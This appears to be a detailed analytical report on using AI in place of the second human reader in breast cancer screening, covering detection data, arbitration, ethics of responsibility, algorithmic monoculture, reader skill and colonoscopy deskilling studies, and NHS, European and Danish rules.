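Both pairs have the same first reader, so the model also shows what each partner contributed that the other did not. The second human flagged 40 cancers that the pair with the AI missed, and the AI flagged 231 that the human pair missed. Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 (88%) and 215 of the 231 (93%) as high-risk. Their definition is broad, covering every invasive cancer, including slow-growing ones, and high-grade in situ cancers. The difference between the two percentages is small enough to be due to chance.

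These results all come from a simulation that stops before arbitration, and real arbitrators in London overruled most of the AI's warnings about later cancers. Even if the ratio of nearly six to one held after arbitration, the detections gained would be in different women from the 40 who lost one.

The value of what second human readers find is in some doubt. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the cancers that only the second reader detected in an English analysis were smaller, of lower grade and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* also found a more favourable grade, although the tumours were otherwise similar. These may be the cancers most worth finding early, or some of them might never have caused harm.

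A second reader's contribution also depends on who that reader is. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes eight radiologists who formed 28 different pairs. Second readings with a consensus discussion found 37 additional cancers, and two breast specialists accounted for 25 of them. An AI that replaced these two specialists as second readers would have to find many more additional cancers to match them than one that replaced the others.

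This matters wherever services pair readers deliberately. De Vries and colleagues report that the Aberdeen centre routinely pairs inexperienced readers with colleagues who have at least three years' experience. If an AI replaced the experienced reader, a novice would be the only person to look at most images.

### Earlier images and the patient's history

Human readers compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which Google's AI cannot do. The comparison matters enough that, according to Kelly and colleagues, UK standards allow a referral rate 2.3 times as high at first screens, when there are no earlier images, as at later ones. When the AI is the second reader, only one person has a chance to notice that a spot has grown, unless the case goes to arbitration. If that person overlooks the change and the AI flags nothing in the new images alone, the woman gets the all-clear.

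But earlier images can also mislead, as they may have done in about half of the cases in which the London arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI. False reassurance from earlier images cannot affect an AI that does not use them, which may be one reason its errors differ from a person's.

Clinicians can also draw on other knowledge. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes an invented 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners because similar patients did well on it. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and has told her about bad experiences with these drugs. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence and make different kinds of mistakes, so neither should automatically prevail.

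Their argument is weaker for screening, where readers don't meet the women. Most of the context a screening reader has is on paper. Eight of the nine NHS services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed ran their workflow on paper worksheets, and staff valued these as a check that each woman got the right result. An AI cannot use them, but better software could fix that without a second human reader.

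### Reasons that an arbitrator can question

A colleague who wants to recall a woman can say why, and an arbitrator can decide whether the reason is good. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, the ethicists Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue that an AI may be unable to explain its conclusion and cannot take responsibility for it. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor may proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but another human gives a third opinion if the AI contradicts it.

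A screening service that uses an AI as second reader and arbitrates only disagreements already follows this rule. Pozzi and colleagues object that another opinion takes time, may add disagreement and may be no less biased than the first. Delay is a serious problem for a patient with a blood clot but a much smaller one in screening, where arbitration is routine and the arbitrators' decision is final.

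If an AI cannot give reasons, the loss depends on how much explanation arbitrators used to get from human readers. Arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study worked from notes and sketches, and for 25.6% of the women at one centre, the paperwork recorded the human reader's opinion but no location. An AI that draws a box always shows where to look. In the Dublin panels and the German consensus meetings, the original readers could attend and answer questions. Replacing a reader with AI therefore removes a participant from such meetings, but may remove only a few written comments where arbitrators rely on paperwork.

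Adding explanations to the AI's output may not replace what a second human would contribute. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can give users a false sense that a result is justified. They consider evidence of an AI's reliability a possible alternative, but this evidence shows how often the AI is right, not whether it is right about the woman whose images the arbitrator is reviewing.

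### Someone to answer for the decision

Kempt and Nagel see sharing responsibility as the purpose of a second opinion. If a colleague persuades a doctor to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, it would be unfair to blame the doctor alone. An AI can influence the doctor in the same way without sharing the blame.

In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study about decisions on implanted defibrillators, one patient insisted that an AI's assessment is data, like the output of a heart monitor, and that only another doctor or scientist can give a second opinion. Several others said they would forgive a doctor's mistake more easily than a machine's.

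*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues in general terms that clinicians are responsible for what they claim to know, for their relationship with the patient and for judging what is right in a particular case. It holds that an AI can bear none of these responsibilities because it lacks consciousness and cannot make moral choices.

Even if that is correct, it doesn't follow that every image needs two human readers, because the first reader and the arbitrator can still answer for their decisions. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers several ways to settle a conflict between a doctor and an AI, including review by a second physician. It describes this option as sensitive to context but costly and possibly subjective, and leaves the duty to act in the patient's interest with the clinician in charge.

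The surveys fit this view better than the view that patients want two people. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 66% of about 1,500 people surveyed at a clinic for breast symptoms would choose a radiologist even if an AI were more accurate. Yet 61% agreed to have their mammogram read by one radiologist and an AI, and only 13% objected. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most of the Serbian women surveyed wanted only radiologists to read mammograms. It also cites a Norwegian study in which women preferred one radiologist with an AI, and a British study in which replacing one reader with an AI was among the most popular options.

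The effect on the remaining reader is harder to settle. Pathologists quoted in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* distinguish a discrepancy, an ordinary difference of professional opinion, from an error, a failure to meet the expected standard. Two colleagues who disagree about a faint shadow have a discrepancy. If a reader clears a woman whom the AI flagged, and she is later found to have cancer, a court might treat the AI's warning as proof of an error. The pathologists did not know how courts would decide, or whether services that combine people and AI need their own standard.

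Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists for *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*. Just over half of the 47 who replied would trust an AI's assessments to a high or fairly high degree. Högberg and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear what kind of critical scrutiny radiologists are expected to apply to an AI, although they are the ones who are liable.

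### Many readers replaced by one system

A large programme has hundreds of second readers, each with different weaknesses. If it replaces them all with the same AI, every woman's second reader will have the same weaknesses.

Suppose that 2% of cancers show a certain faint sign and that one in ten human readers tends to overlook it. With human second readers, about 0.2% of all cancers lose the benefit of a second look for this reason. With an AI, the figure is 2% if it has the same weakness and zero if it doesn't. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has the weakness, the expected loss is the same as with human readers, but repeated misses are more likely. When a woman's slow-growing cancer shows the sign at two screenings, the chance that both human second readers overlook it is one in 100. With an unchanged AI, the chance is one in ten, because a system that overlooked the sign once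 will do so again.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing one algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than whatever any member would use alone. Their main examples are employers and lenders assessing applicants. A woman usually has only one screening service, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt some of the usual objections to a single shared algorithm, but agree that several different algorithms provide more information if the single one is no better than each of them. If an AI is clearly better than the average second reader, a programme has to weigh that advantage against the loss of variety.

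Human readers may also be less varied than they seem. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared AI models and dermatologists on the same images of skin disease. Within each group, members tended to be right or wrong about the same patients, and this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. The models were especially uniform on darker skin, while the dermatologists' agreement did not vary with skin tone. Errors shared by AI models may therefore fall more heavily on particular groups of patients.

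Buying AIs from several companies would restore only part of the variety. Toups and colleagues also tested three commercial systems that recognise emotions in faces. On one set of images, the systems made errors on 28%, 34% and 39% of cases. All three failed together on 15%, compared with the roughly 4% expected if their errors had been unrelated. One possible reason is shared training data. Experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) show that systems trained on the same data are more likely to fail the same people.

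One advantage of a shared error is that a developer can correct it everywhere at once. But someone has to notice it first, and Kelly and colleagues warn that an unnoticed blind spot could do harm at scale. Updates may also do little for the people whom other systems fail too. When one of the commercial systems in Toups's study improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on cases that the other systems had also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on.

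Several AIs that discuss a case are not necessarily several opinions. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined systems in which language models play different medical specialists, exchange views and write a joint answer. An automated auditor checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure:

- In 98% of cases, the models at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence.
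- In 29%, the final answer gave too much weight to a model's assigned role or another source of authority.
- In 5%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

Medical experts who checked a sample rejected 48 of the 200 failures the auditor had reported, so the true rates may be lower. A single repetition was enough to count a case, which makes the 98% less alarming than it looks. But Zhu and colleagues' distinction is useful for any second opinion. Agreement confirms a result only if each party has examined the evidence rather than repeated what it has heard.

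By this standard, an AI that sees only the images is a more independent second reader than a colleague who can see the first opinion. Hiding the first opinion from that colleague would let the service keep both its variety and its independence. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, recommended hiding it after surveys of 49 UK units, because doing so also gives the best view of how each reader performs.

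### Which profession does the remaining work

Second readers are often not radiologists. In *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands*, Rogers, Bradley and colleagues (2012) counted 37 radiologists and 34 advanced practitioners among the people who read screening images in the region between 2008 and 2011. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* reports that in some UK practices radiographers do both readings, and radiologists see only the cases on which the radiographers disagree.

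At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, AI halved the ordinary readings and more than doubled the arbitrations. A shortage of radiologists was one reason to buy the AI, but if radiographers did all the reading there and radiologists did all the arbitration, it would have replaced a radiographer and given the radiologists more work.

A service could respond by training radiographers to arbitrate. Warren's arbitrators included four consultant radiographers, so this is possible at least for the most senior. Whoever arbitrates spends less time reading ordinary images and more time deciding between a colleague and a machine, usually about women who do not have cancer. Of the three parts of preservation in kind, this arrangement most clearly alters role, and it does so even if cancer detection is equal.

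### Whether anything of value is lost

The best argument that nothing is lost when an AI replaces the second reader is based on accuracy. Bjerring and Busch, whose 2021 paper Pozzi and colleagues discuss, argue that doctors who take seriously their duty to be right will bring their verdicts into line with a superior AI. A screening programme has a simpler version of this duty, because it employs second readers to catch cancers that the first reader misses. If an AI catches more of them, keeping the human for variety or shared responsibility means that some women are diagnosed later. The first reader and the arbitrator can still give reasons and answer for mistakes, and many women are content with one human reader.

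Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of AI superiority are often inflated and that accuracy is only one of the things that matter in medicine. Their first point is somewhat persuasive in screening. The AI's lead over the second human was large before arbitration, but in London most of it disappeared afterwards, and the rest could be due to chance. The argument from duty holds only if the AI is superior, which a non-inferior result doesn't establish.

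Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, argue that agreement between doctors needs justification as much as disagreement does, because two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. Doctors provide that justification by exchanging reasons, which is also how they test each other's expertise. An AI that agrees gives no reasons, so a doctor who treats its agreement as confirmation may be accepting it naively.

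In London, the first reader and the AI both cleared between 86% and 89% of the women, so no second person would have looked at those images. If first readers began to rely on the AI to catch what they missed, no colleague would be there to notice.

Jongsma and Sand accept that if agreement needs checking too, as their argument implies, a second human has to review every case and the AI saves no time. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule of disagreement, and suggest more understandable AI and better training for the doctors who oversee it. They also concede that an AI's lack of reasons matters less in simple visual tasks, where the link between the image and the disease is well understood.

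Their account describes a consultation between doctors better than routine screening. Two human readers who both clear a mammogram don't normally discuss it. A service trusts their agreement because few of the women they clear turn out to have cancer before the next screen. An AI and a human reader can build a similar record, but this takes three years, and the record may no longer apply after the software or X-ray machine changes.

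Replacing the second human reader with AI takes away less from an individual clear result than the ethical argument suggests. The loss is greater when readers meet to discuss difficult cases, when an experienced colleague covers for a novice, and when a woman who asks how her cancer was missed can get an explanation from only one reader instead of two.

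## Whether readers keep their skill when they read less

When an AI takes over the second readings, a service has to choose between giving each person less to read and employing fewer people. Either choice could affect skill, because people who read less get less practice and a smaller team has fewer training places for newcomers.

### Fewer readings or fewer readers

The arbitrators in the London study by Warren and colleagues read an average of 6,000 examinations a year, with individual totals from 2,300 to 15,000. Replacing the second reader with AI cut human readings by 46%, allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process. If a team of ten people who each read 6,000 examinations a year keeps all its staff, each person's total falls to 6,000 × 0.54 = 3,240. If each person continues to read 6,000, the remaining work needs only 5.4 people.

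The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2023), requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. At least 4,000 must be screening cases and at least 1,500 must be first readings, although a later passage on auditing gives the minimum for first readings as 1,000. The table shows the options for the team of ten, assuming that all 6,000 examinations are screening cases.

| Staffing | Readers | Screening readings per reader | First readings per reader |
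|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, no AI | 10 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| AI as second reader, all staff stay | 10 | 3,240 | 3,000 |
| AI, each reader just meets the screening minimum | 8.1 | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| AI, each reader meets the full minimum from screening alone | 6.5 | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| AI, each reader keeps the old volume | 5.4 | 6,000 | 5,600 |

The team could keep eight of its ten readers and still meet the rule if each also read up to 1,000 cases from women with symptoms. If all ten stayed, none would read enough screening cases to meet the minimum.

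Nearly all the lost readings are second readings, though. Someone still reads each woman's images first, so if a team keeps its staff, each person does as many first readings as before. Where second readers can see the first opinion and tend to copy it, a second reading is probably weaker practice than a first one, so the loss of practice may be smaller than 46%.

National figures suggest that a 46% cut would affect most English readers. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) examined the records of 759 readers in the English programme between 2014 and 2017. A quarter of the radiologists read more than about 7,000 screening examinations a year. The cut would take a reader at that level to about 3,800, so more than three-quarters of the radiologists would read fewer than 4,000 if staff numbers did not change. The same is true of the radiographers. However, the minimum is not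 strictly enforced, since 42% of the readers were already reading fewer than 5,000 screening cases a year.

### What volume does for accuracy

The minimum of 5,000 was originally based on expert opinion. Other countries have set very different minimums, from 480 in the United States to 2,000 in Australia. Researchers used English records to examine how reading volume relates to performance. They measured performance only on first readings, because second readers may have seen a colleague's opinion.

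| Cases read per year | Recall rate | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers who read more cases found the same number of cancers with fewer recalls. Under the study's statistical model, a reader who went from 6,000 cases a year to 3,240 would recall about 5.6% of women instead of 5.1%. That is roughly five more recalls per 1,000 women, and arbitration would dismiss some of them.

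In the same data, however, readers with low volumes more often cleared women whose cancer the other reader then found. The rate was 0.97 per 1,000 for those reading 2,000 cases a year and 0.46 for those reading 15,000. The researchers warn that pairing and arbitration practices may distort these figures. If the pattern is real, people who read less depend more on the second reader, whom an AI would replace. The records also contain no interval cancers, so they cannot be used to count the cancers both readers missed.

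Studies elsewhere mostly agree that volume affects false alarms more than detection. The same paper summarises Norwegian data on 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists, which suggested that 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year was best. In Quebec, radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32% more accurate than those who read 500 to 999, again mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A small Scottish study found no relationship. According to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy. A reader with 3,240 cases would be just above that minimum.

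None of these studies shows what happens when a reader's workload falls, because they compare readers who have different workloads. The English researchers point out that services may give more work to readers who are already accurate, and they had no data on years of experience. Someone who has read 6,000 cases a year for 15 years may lose little skill by dropping to 3,240, whereas a new reader who never reads more than that may take much longer to become good.

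### Other ways the work could change skill

With AI, readers read fewer cases, and a larger share of them are arbitrations. The London centre that arbitrated only disagreements had one arbitration for every 52 ordinary readings with two human readers, and one for every 11 with AI. At the centre that arbitrated all recalls, the ratio went from one for every 18 to one for every seven. Arbitration exercises a different skill, because the arbitrator judges a spot that has already been marked as suspicious. A reader who spends more time on arbitration therefore gets less practice at finding cancers that nobody has pointed out.

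The mix would change much more if no one read the images with low AI scores. If readers skipped the roughly 59% of examinations that the AI labelled normal in the German PRAIM study, cancers would be about 2.4 times as common among the examinations they did read. Seeing cancers more often might keep readers alert and give them more to learn from. But they would also see far fewer normal breasts, and so have less chance to learn how much normal breasts vary.

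Readers also learn from cancers they missed but a colleague found. An audit template from the Royal College of Radiologists advises services to show readers the cancers that only one of the two detected, since these are often subtle. But by the English model, someone reading 6,000 cases a year, half of them first, would clear only about two women a year whose cancer a colleague then found. An AI second reader could also reveal missed cancers, perhaps more often, but only when arbitrators accept its warning or a later diagnosis proves it right. Under triage, only one person would read the low-scoring images, so that reader would have no colleague's reading to compare with their own.

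The supply of new readers depends on posts as well as images. If each reader stays for 25 years, a team of ten has a vacancy every two and a half years on average, and a team of 5.4 has one about every four and a half. Fewer vacancies give a service less reason to train anyone. That might not matter while the AI works, but a programme that had to switch it off after a fault would need more readers than it had trained. A service also cannot produce experienced readers quickly, because the NHS guidance asks new consultants who want to arbitrate to have read at least 5,000 cases as trainees.

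### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after routine use

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The most important growths to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

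Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give people time to get used to it.

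The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

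The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. If their performance did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths, but they found too few advanced ones to rule out a decline there too.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to an AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That is a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge, which fits the timing better because someone with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget how to recognise a growth in three months. They also note that if AI use lowers the same clinicians' unaided results, a trial comparing aided with unaided examinations will make the AI look more useful than it is.

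### What else could explain the fall

The study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have affected the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. With more examinations to do, endoscopists may have done each one faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they took.

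The patients may have differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection. The statistical analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it grouped age only as under 60 and 60 or over. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period.

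Another doubt comes from the later examinations with AI, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% earlier without it. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. The endoscopists may have become so much worse that even the AI could not make up for it. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists were in more of a hurry, either of which would lower detection both with and without AI.

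Much of the fall came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Unusually high results tend to drop on a second measurement even when nothing has happened, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

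### Norway: taking the AI away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The study covered 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

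| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found neither lasting improvement nor deskilling. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced group, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The study also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline like the Polish one, which did not show up in advanced adenomas. And because the AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' results, they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

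The two studies also address different questions, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI use ends, in which case both findings could be correct. The Polish situation is closer to that of a breast screening service that introduces AI permanently, because its readers would never stop using it. The Norwegian result is more relevant to whether readers can recover their skill if a service has to switch its AI off.

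### Japan: three years of mixed use

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reported on a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived maintained a higher rate in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change there. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some harm.

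Henry and East (2026) drew the opposite lesson in their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noted that the group without AI had significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They think the AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. That would be a harm during AI use and would not show that anyone had lost skill.

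The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, and 16 cancers and 72 high-grade adenomas with it. It attributes the differences to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, arguing that an endoscopist would hardly overlook cancers averaging 2 cm across. The reply puts high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but 79 and 72 cases in two groups of 2,356 patients each are 3.4% and 3.1%. The published percentages would make sense if they were shares of all the growths found, in which case an AI that found many extra small growths would lower the percentage of serious ones without anyone missing them. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because the groups were the same size and almost twice as many cancers were found without AI.

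### Whether AI teaches trainees

If AI marks taught people what to look for, trainees should still do better after the marks are removed. The Norwegian trainees improved clearly while they used the AI, but afterwards their adjusted results were about the same as at the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit. But the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and the experience trainees gained in that time would normally bring some improvement even without AI.

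The Japanese reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025) in which trainees who had used AI in their initial training had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. Other differences between the trainees could also explain this result. So far, there is stronger evidence that AI helps trainees while they are using it than that they learn from it.

### No direct measurement in breast screening

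No published study seems to have measured how well breast screening readers perform without AI after months or years of working with it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of this kind across medicine and found only the Polish study. It missed the Norwegian and Japanese work, but none of that work is about mammography.

The nearest evidence is a 2020 experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman. According to Budzyń and colleagues, who cite it, people searching for breast cancer on mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An experiment like this can show a change in attention, but not whether an ability fades over the years.

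Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to mammography. An endoscopist has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall while the AI draws boxes on the live picture. A first reader in breast screening judges a finished image and, if the AI is the second reader, can do so before seeing its result. This reader practises unaided reading every day, but may read less carefully knowing that the AI will also check the image. The comparison with colonoscopy is closer when the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, as in MASAI.

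This difference gives services with an AI second reader an easy way to look for a decline. They already record the first reader's opinion, and could compare it with the cancers found by the AI, arbitration and later diagnoses. They would need to do this for whole teams. A person who does 3,000 first readings a year sees about 23 women with a screen-detected cancer. If the share missed rose from 10% to 20%, that person would miss four or five instead of two, which could be bad luck. A team of ten would miss about 46 instead of 23, which could hardly be chance. Cancers that both the reader and the AI missed would be found only later.

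A firmer answer would require a randomised crossover trial, which Budzyń and colleagues call for in colonoscopy. In breast screening, readers could work for some months with AI and some without, in random order, and read comparable sets of images unaided at the end of each period.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Services could try several ways of protecting readers' skill, but no one appears to have tested whether any of them prevents a decline among people who work with AI.

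**Regular unaided reading** is the most obvious option. A service could switch the AI off for some of its images and have two people read them as before, which would also let readers compare their judgements with a colleague's again. Raising each member of the team of ten from 3,240 to 4,000 screening readings a year would take 7,600 extra readings, or 28% of the 27,600 that the AI had saved. Raising them to 5,000 would take 64%.

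The Polish study is a reason for caution about relying on unaided sessions to preserve skill. Its endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the later period, and if the decline was real, that practice did not prevent it. Unaided sessions may therefore be more useful for detecting a decline than for preventing one.

A service could also keep its readers' volumes up by reading images for services that are short of staff. The NHS already allows this, provided that the helping service's own readers stay above the minimum, according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*. But few services would need the help if they all bought the same AI.

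Test sets with known outcomes give readers feedback within minutes instead of years. NHS readers already have to take part in external quality assurance schemes and, once a year, compare their results with their everyday figures. For a service that uses AI, the most useful sets would include cancers the AI had missed, because the service depends on people to find those.

Test results are only a rough guide to ordinary work. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than a normal day's images, and readers know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. If the problem is a loss of attention, readers could do well on the test and still read carelessly in their daily work. Slipping test cases into the daily images would avoid this, but the service would have to keep the invented results out of real women's records.

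**Rotation through arbitration** would spread the growing number of disputed cases across the team. The NHS guidance says that consensus panels can teach inexperienced readers if an experienced person leads them. These panels could replace some of the conversation lost with the second reader, but they provide little practice in searching. Single arbitrators and panel leaders should meet the same minimum of 4,000 screening cases a year, so if a team kept all its staff on 3,240 each, nobody would qualify for either role.

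**Protected training lists** would reserve images for trainees to read before they see anyone else's opinion, including the AI's. The NHS software makes this fairly easy, because trainees can enter their results even after a case has closed, and the program doesn't use them to decide whether to recall the woman. The 27,600 readings that the AI saves the team of ten would be enough for five trainees to read 5,000 cases each, so images are not in short supply. A service would need money for the trainees' salaries and time for experienced readers to go through mistakes with them, and both would come out of the budget and working week that the AI was meant to relieve.

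## How many humans the rules require, and the trial testing fewer

The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires two human readers, so an English breast screening service that replaced its second reader with an AI would be breaking the rules. A large British trial, EDITH, is now testing whether one human reader is enough for most women.

### The NHS rule and its software

Under the guidance, two radiographers may read together, but if one person arbitrates between them, that person must be a third reader at consultant level. Each service chooses its own arbitration rule, although the guidance strongly advises services that recall too many women to arbitrate every recall. A service whose recall rate rose with AI might therefore have to arbitrate more cases than planned.

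Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening software required a reason for recall, which Google's AI could not give. The software also had no way to record the AI's results automatically. They concluded that the NHS would have to change both its guidelines and its software.

People could supply the missing reasons. If the first reader also recommends a recall, that reader's reason is already on record. If only the AI recommends it, an arbitrator who confirms the recall can enter a reason. The assessment clinic would then know what to look for.

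### European and Italian advice

The July 2026 version of the European Commission's guidelines suggests double reading with consensus or arbitration. It advises against single reading supported by AI, but suggests giving AI support to two human readers. All three recommendations are conditional, so they allow for local circumstances. The certainty of the evidence is moderate for double reading and very low for both recommendations on AI.

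The AI recommendations also predate the final results of MASAI, the Swedish triage trial, by two and a half years. According to the European Commission's *Working groups*, the guideline group decided on them in July 2023.

The same guidelines suggest that each reader should read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year. A reader whose total fell from 6,000 to 3,240 because of AI would be below that range too.

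Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *ESR Essentials*, give the position of the European Society of Breast Imaging. They regard AI as a "non-obligatory aid" whose findings radiologists may always overrule, and note that long-term outcome data are lacking.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new national guidelines from Italian specialists suggest using AI to choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The guidelines advise against replacing the second reader with AI because, AuntMinnieEurope reports, the specialists don't consider the technology mature enough for such widespread use. Neither recommendation is binding.

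For most women, the two arrangements differ less than this advice implies. If the AI flags nothing suspicious and the first reader agrees, only one person reads the images under either arrangement. The arrangements differ on suspicious images, which always get two human readers under triage. Triage is also supported by a large randomised trial, while the evidence for replacing the second reader comes mainly from old records and from studies in which two people still read everyone's images.

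### Where AI already replaces a reader

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI in place of one reader since 18 November 2021. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) describes the system. Vejborg heads the region's screening programme and chairs the national database that monitors screening quality, so her account is official but not independent.

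The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 100. For low scores, the AI counts as the first reader and one radiologist as the second. If they disagree, the case goes to consensus, where a radiologist always makes the decision. Two radiologists read all the other examinations with the AI's help.

The region's arrangement is more cautious than the one it had simulated beforehand, in which the AI cleared the lowest-scoring images and recalled the women with the highest scores on its own. In the region's arrangement, a radiologist still reads every image and the AI is not allowed to recall anyone.

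According to *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*, human readings fell by 33.5% in the first 11 months. The recall rate fell from 3.09% before AI to 2.46% with it, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women. About half of the increase was in situ cancers.

The two groups of women were screened in different periods, which limits both comparisons. The recall rate had been about 2.5% in the previous screening round, so the fall may partly be a return to normal after an unusually high year. The women screened with AI also seem to have waited longer since their last mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow. Detection was higher with AI even among women with similar waits, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of three groups.

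By the end of 2022, radiologists reading alone had recalled 215 of the 53,438 women with low scores, and 14 of those recalled had cancer, or about one cancer for every 3,800 readings. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the last examination, which the AI could not detect because it had no earlier images. A second radiologist might have found more, but the programme will learn about those only from its interval cancers, which Vejborg named as the next thing to study.

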